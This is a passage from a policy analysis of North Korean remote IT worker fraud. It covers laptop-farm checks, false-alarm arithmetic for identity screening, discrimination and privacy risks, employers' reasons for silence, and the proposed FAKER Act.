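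Employers can also control where the laptop goes. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, lists as a warning sign a delivery address that doesn't match the applicant's claimed home or documents. The FBI advises companies to ask for more proof before sending a laptop to such an address. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, suggests that employees show photo identification on delivery or collect the laptop from a colleague.

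Requiring new hires to collect their laptops in person would hurt laptop farms that depend on stolen names. Chapman, who could receive parcels for 68 people, could not have shown up as each of them. A facilitator who lends a real identity could still collect the laptop and plug it in at home, but each identity would then need its own willing person. AI can't supply these people, so a team with plenty of AI is limited mainly by how many it can recruit, and this check means it needs more of them.

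### When the stand-in is real

An identity check establishes that a document belongs to the person showing it. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, the nail salon worker, passed because he showed his own licence and passport. He would also have passed a perfect document scan and met Coinbase's citizenship rule.

Gerut reports that a different man attended the daily online meetings, so Vong could still have failed a later check. The FBI advises employers to keep images from interviews and compare them with later calls. A real identity also comes with a real employment record, and Vong's record led to his dismissal.

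Some stand-ins also attend every meeting, as Americans did for the team that Nisos watched. An employer then has to look at how the laptop behaves. Amazon found a false employee after noticing a suspicious delay between a contractor's keystrokes and their arrival, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800*. A team could avoid the delay by having the stand-in do all the typing, but would then need a full-time helper for every job.

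Monitoring often comes too late to protect a company's information. In its October 2026 notice, the FBI writes that the workers "almost always exfiltrate data", because most of them have to record their screens to prove to their superiors that they are working. Those superiors may therefore have recordings of the source code before the employer notices anything wrong.

The best-known figure for the success of employers' checks comes from Schmidt, who says Amazon has blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get IT jobs. It is hard to know how many hires this prevented. If each attempt was one application, 1,800 of them would have led to less than one offer at the success rate of the team that Nisos watched, and about 16 at the rate of the smaller team that the Wall Street Journal followed.

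### False alarms among 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for remote jobs and 50 of them are disguised workers. A check that catches 90 percent of disguised workers and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest applicants would flag 45 disguised workers and 199 honest applicants. Although the check is accurate, only about 18 percent of the people it flags would be disguised workers, because there are so many more honest applicants.

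If the company rejected all 244 flagged applicants, about four out of five of them would be honest. It could instead give them a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the second flags about 40 of the 45 disguised workers but only 4 of the 199 honest applicants. About 91 percent of those who fail both checks are then disguised workers, but nine or ten disguised workers get through instead of five.

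| What the company does | Disguised workers flagged, of 50 | Honest applicants flagged, of 9,950 | Share of flagged people who are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one check | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Flags people who fail both of two independent checks | About 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Flags people who fail either check | 49 or 50 | 394 | 11% |
| Flags people who fail both, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | About 40 | 60 | 40% |
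| Uses one check that wrongly flags 10.5% | 45 | 1,045 | 4% |
| Uses one identity check, and every disguised worker has a real stand-in | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |

The fourth row shows the problem with pairing two checks of the same kind. A document scan and a selfie may both fail because the applicant has a bad phone camera. A document scan and a comparison of bank accounts are much less likely to fail for the same reason, so they make a better pair.

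The fifth row uses a measured error rate, the lowest of five products tested in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). The study, run with a US government agency, had 3,991 people photograph their identity cards and faces with their own phones. The products wrongly rejected between 10.5 and 53.1 percent of them. Products may have improved since the trial ended in April 2024, and an employer can let people try again, but real checks can still wrongly reject far more people than the 2 percent in the example.

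In the last row, the identity check has become useless because a genuine person with a genuine passport fails it only as often as honest applicants do. The people it flags are therefore no more likely to be false applicants than people picked at random.

The result also depends on how many applicants are false. Endorsed, a start-up that detects fraudulent applications, found patterns of North Korean fraud in half of the applications for remote IT jobs (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). If half of the 10,000 applicants were false, the first check would flag 4,500 of them and only 100 honest people, and the employer could do without a second check. But Endorsed benefits from a high figure, and the Bangladeshi freelancers might fit some of the same patterns. If the true number is nearer to 50 in 10,000, an employer who believes Endorsed's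 figure will treat many honest applicants as frauds.

The FBI seems to share this concern. It told companies in October that no single sign is reliable and that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false alarms. It recommends combining many weak signs and having people review the results.

### What honest applicants lose

One of the five products that Fatima and colleagues tested rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than its overall error rate could explain. Two others showed no significant differences between groups. An employer would have to test a product on a varied group of people to find out whether its error rates differ between groups.

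American law limits how employers can act on a suspicion. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring decisions based on race or national origin, and immigration law forbids discrimination by citizenship status. Welling and colleagues advise companies to apply the same checks to everyone in similar jobs, and to act on facts such as mismatched documents rather than on an accent or surname. Their firm sells this kind of advice, but the risk of discrimination is clear when the people being sought are Koreans who often pose as Chinese or Japanese.

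The FBI's advice and the lawyers' advice partly conflict. The FBI writes that requiring an American passport or several forms of identification can hinder disguised workers. Welling and colleagues warn that an employer verifying someone's right to work may break the law by asking for particular documents or for more than the law requires. They also warn against restricting jobs to citizens without a legal basis. It is probably safest to keep the legal check of work rights separate from the security check, and to make the security check the same for every applicant.

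Lists of suspicious names include many that belong to Americans whose identities the workers stole, so a company that blocks everyone on such a list also blocks victims of the fraud.

Employers who follow all this advice create a privacy risk, because they will hold passport scans, face images, fingerprints and records of where employees log in and how they type. A disguised worker with access to the personnel system could steal documents needed for the next scheme. Employers can reduce the risk by collecting fingerprints only for sensitive jobs and deleting rejected applicants' images soon after the decision, but without those images they can't recognise the same face in a later application.

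Welling and colleagues say that dismissed workers reapply under new names, and they tell companies to expect this. A former worker knows what the company's interviewers ask and which skills it needs.

### Why employers keep quiet

A company can break sanctions without knowing it, so reporting a disguised worker means admitting a violation and perhaps telling customers that a stranger has seen their data. State law may also require the company to issue the worker's final pay cheque promptly, while sanctions law generally forbids paying someone linked to North Korea. Welling and colleagues suggest taking legal advice and perhaps holding the money in a blocked account.

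Employers therefore have a reason to dismiss the person and say nothing, which leaves the next employer to deal with the same worker. Reports would be particularly valuable now that laptop farms are small. If five companies each have one laptop at the same address, each may see only its own, and only someone who collects reports from all five can see the farm.

If companies shared information about suspected workers directly with each other, an honest programmer could lose several jobs instead of one over a mistaken accusation. Lawyers also list defamation among the claims an employer might face. Sharing addresses, bank details and document numbers after a human review would be safer than sharing lists of suspected people.

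### Arrests, sanctions and host countries

Employers' checks can stop a placement before any wages are paid, while prosecutors usually act after the money has gone. Raids also reach only a small share of the jobs. The lowest official income estimate implies roughly 6,400 placements a year. If each of the 187 devices seized in Texas had served one job, they would account for about 3 percent of that total.

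Prosecution deters facilitators more than employers' checks do. Someone who fails one employer's check can try another the same day, but Chapman, a facilitator, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. AI can't replace facilitators, so if fewer people were willing to help, disguised workers would get fewer jobs however good the models become. Some facilitators don't know they are breaking the law, though, and the threat of prosecution doesn't deter them.

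Sanctions designations give banks and cryptocurrency exchanges names to block. Employers can also check applicants against a sanctions list, which is cheap and may be legally required, but this will very rarely find a disguised worker because nobody on the list would apply for a job under their own name.

Pressure on host countries could in principle achieve the most, since a single raid on a dormitory in Dandong could end dozens of jobs. The main obstacle is China's reluctance to act. Expelled workers could also keep working from Pyongyang, though with more supervision and probably a worse internet connection.

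### The North Korean FAKER Act

Two members of Congress want the State Department to push harder on North Korean IT worker fronts. Young Kim, a California Republican, introduced the North Korean Fraudulent Applicants Knowingly Enriching the Regime (FAKER) Act on 27 July 2026, and Radio Seoul's *Young Kim Leads Bipartisan Bill to Block North Korean IT Worker Fronts* names the Democrat Ami Bera as her partner. In June, Kim had tried to attach much the same text to a larger bill through the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

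The US House of Representatives' *North Korean FAKER Act* (2026) would authorise the secretary of state to align sanctions with allies and to use security assistance or economic penalties to press countries that host the workers. The secretary could also offer larger rewards for information and work with banks, security companies and online job marketplaces on issues including AI and synthetic identities. Congress would get a report within 180 days and then one a year for two years.

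Most of the bill permits the State Department to do what it already can. For example, the department helped issue the joint alert four days after Kim introduced the bill. The reports could be more useful, especially if they included how long placements last and what they pay, but the bill doesn't require the department to include those figures or publish anything.

The bill also places no duty on employers or platforms, and it doesn't protect companies that report disguised workers. When introducing it, Kim said that American companies "should not be unknowingly bankrolling" North Korea's weapons (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2026). A promise not to fine companies that report promptly would do more to expose such cases, though Congress would have to write it so that careless employers couldn't use it to excuse skipping checks. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9963 (119th)* lists the bill as referred to the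 House Foreign Affairs Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, Kim and Bera will have to introduce it again.
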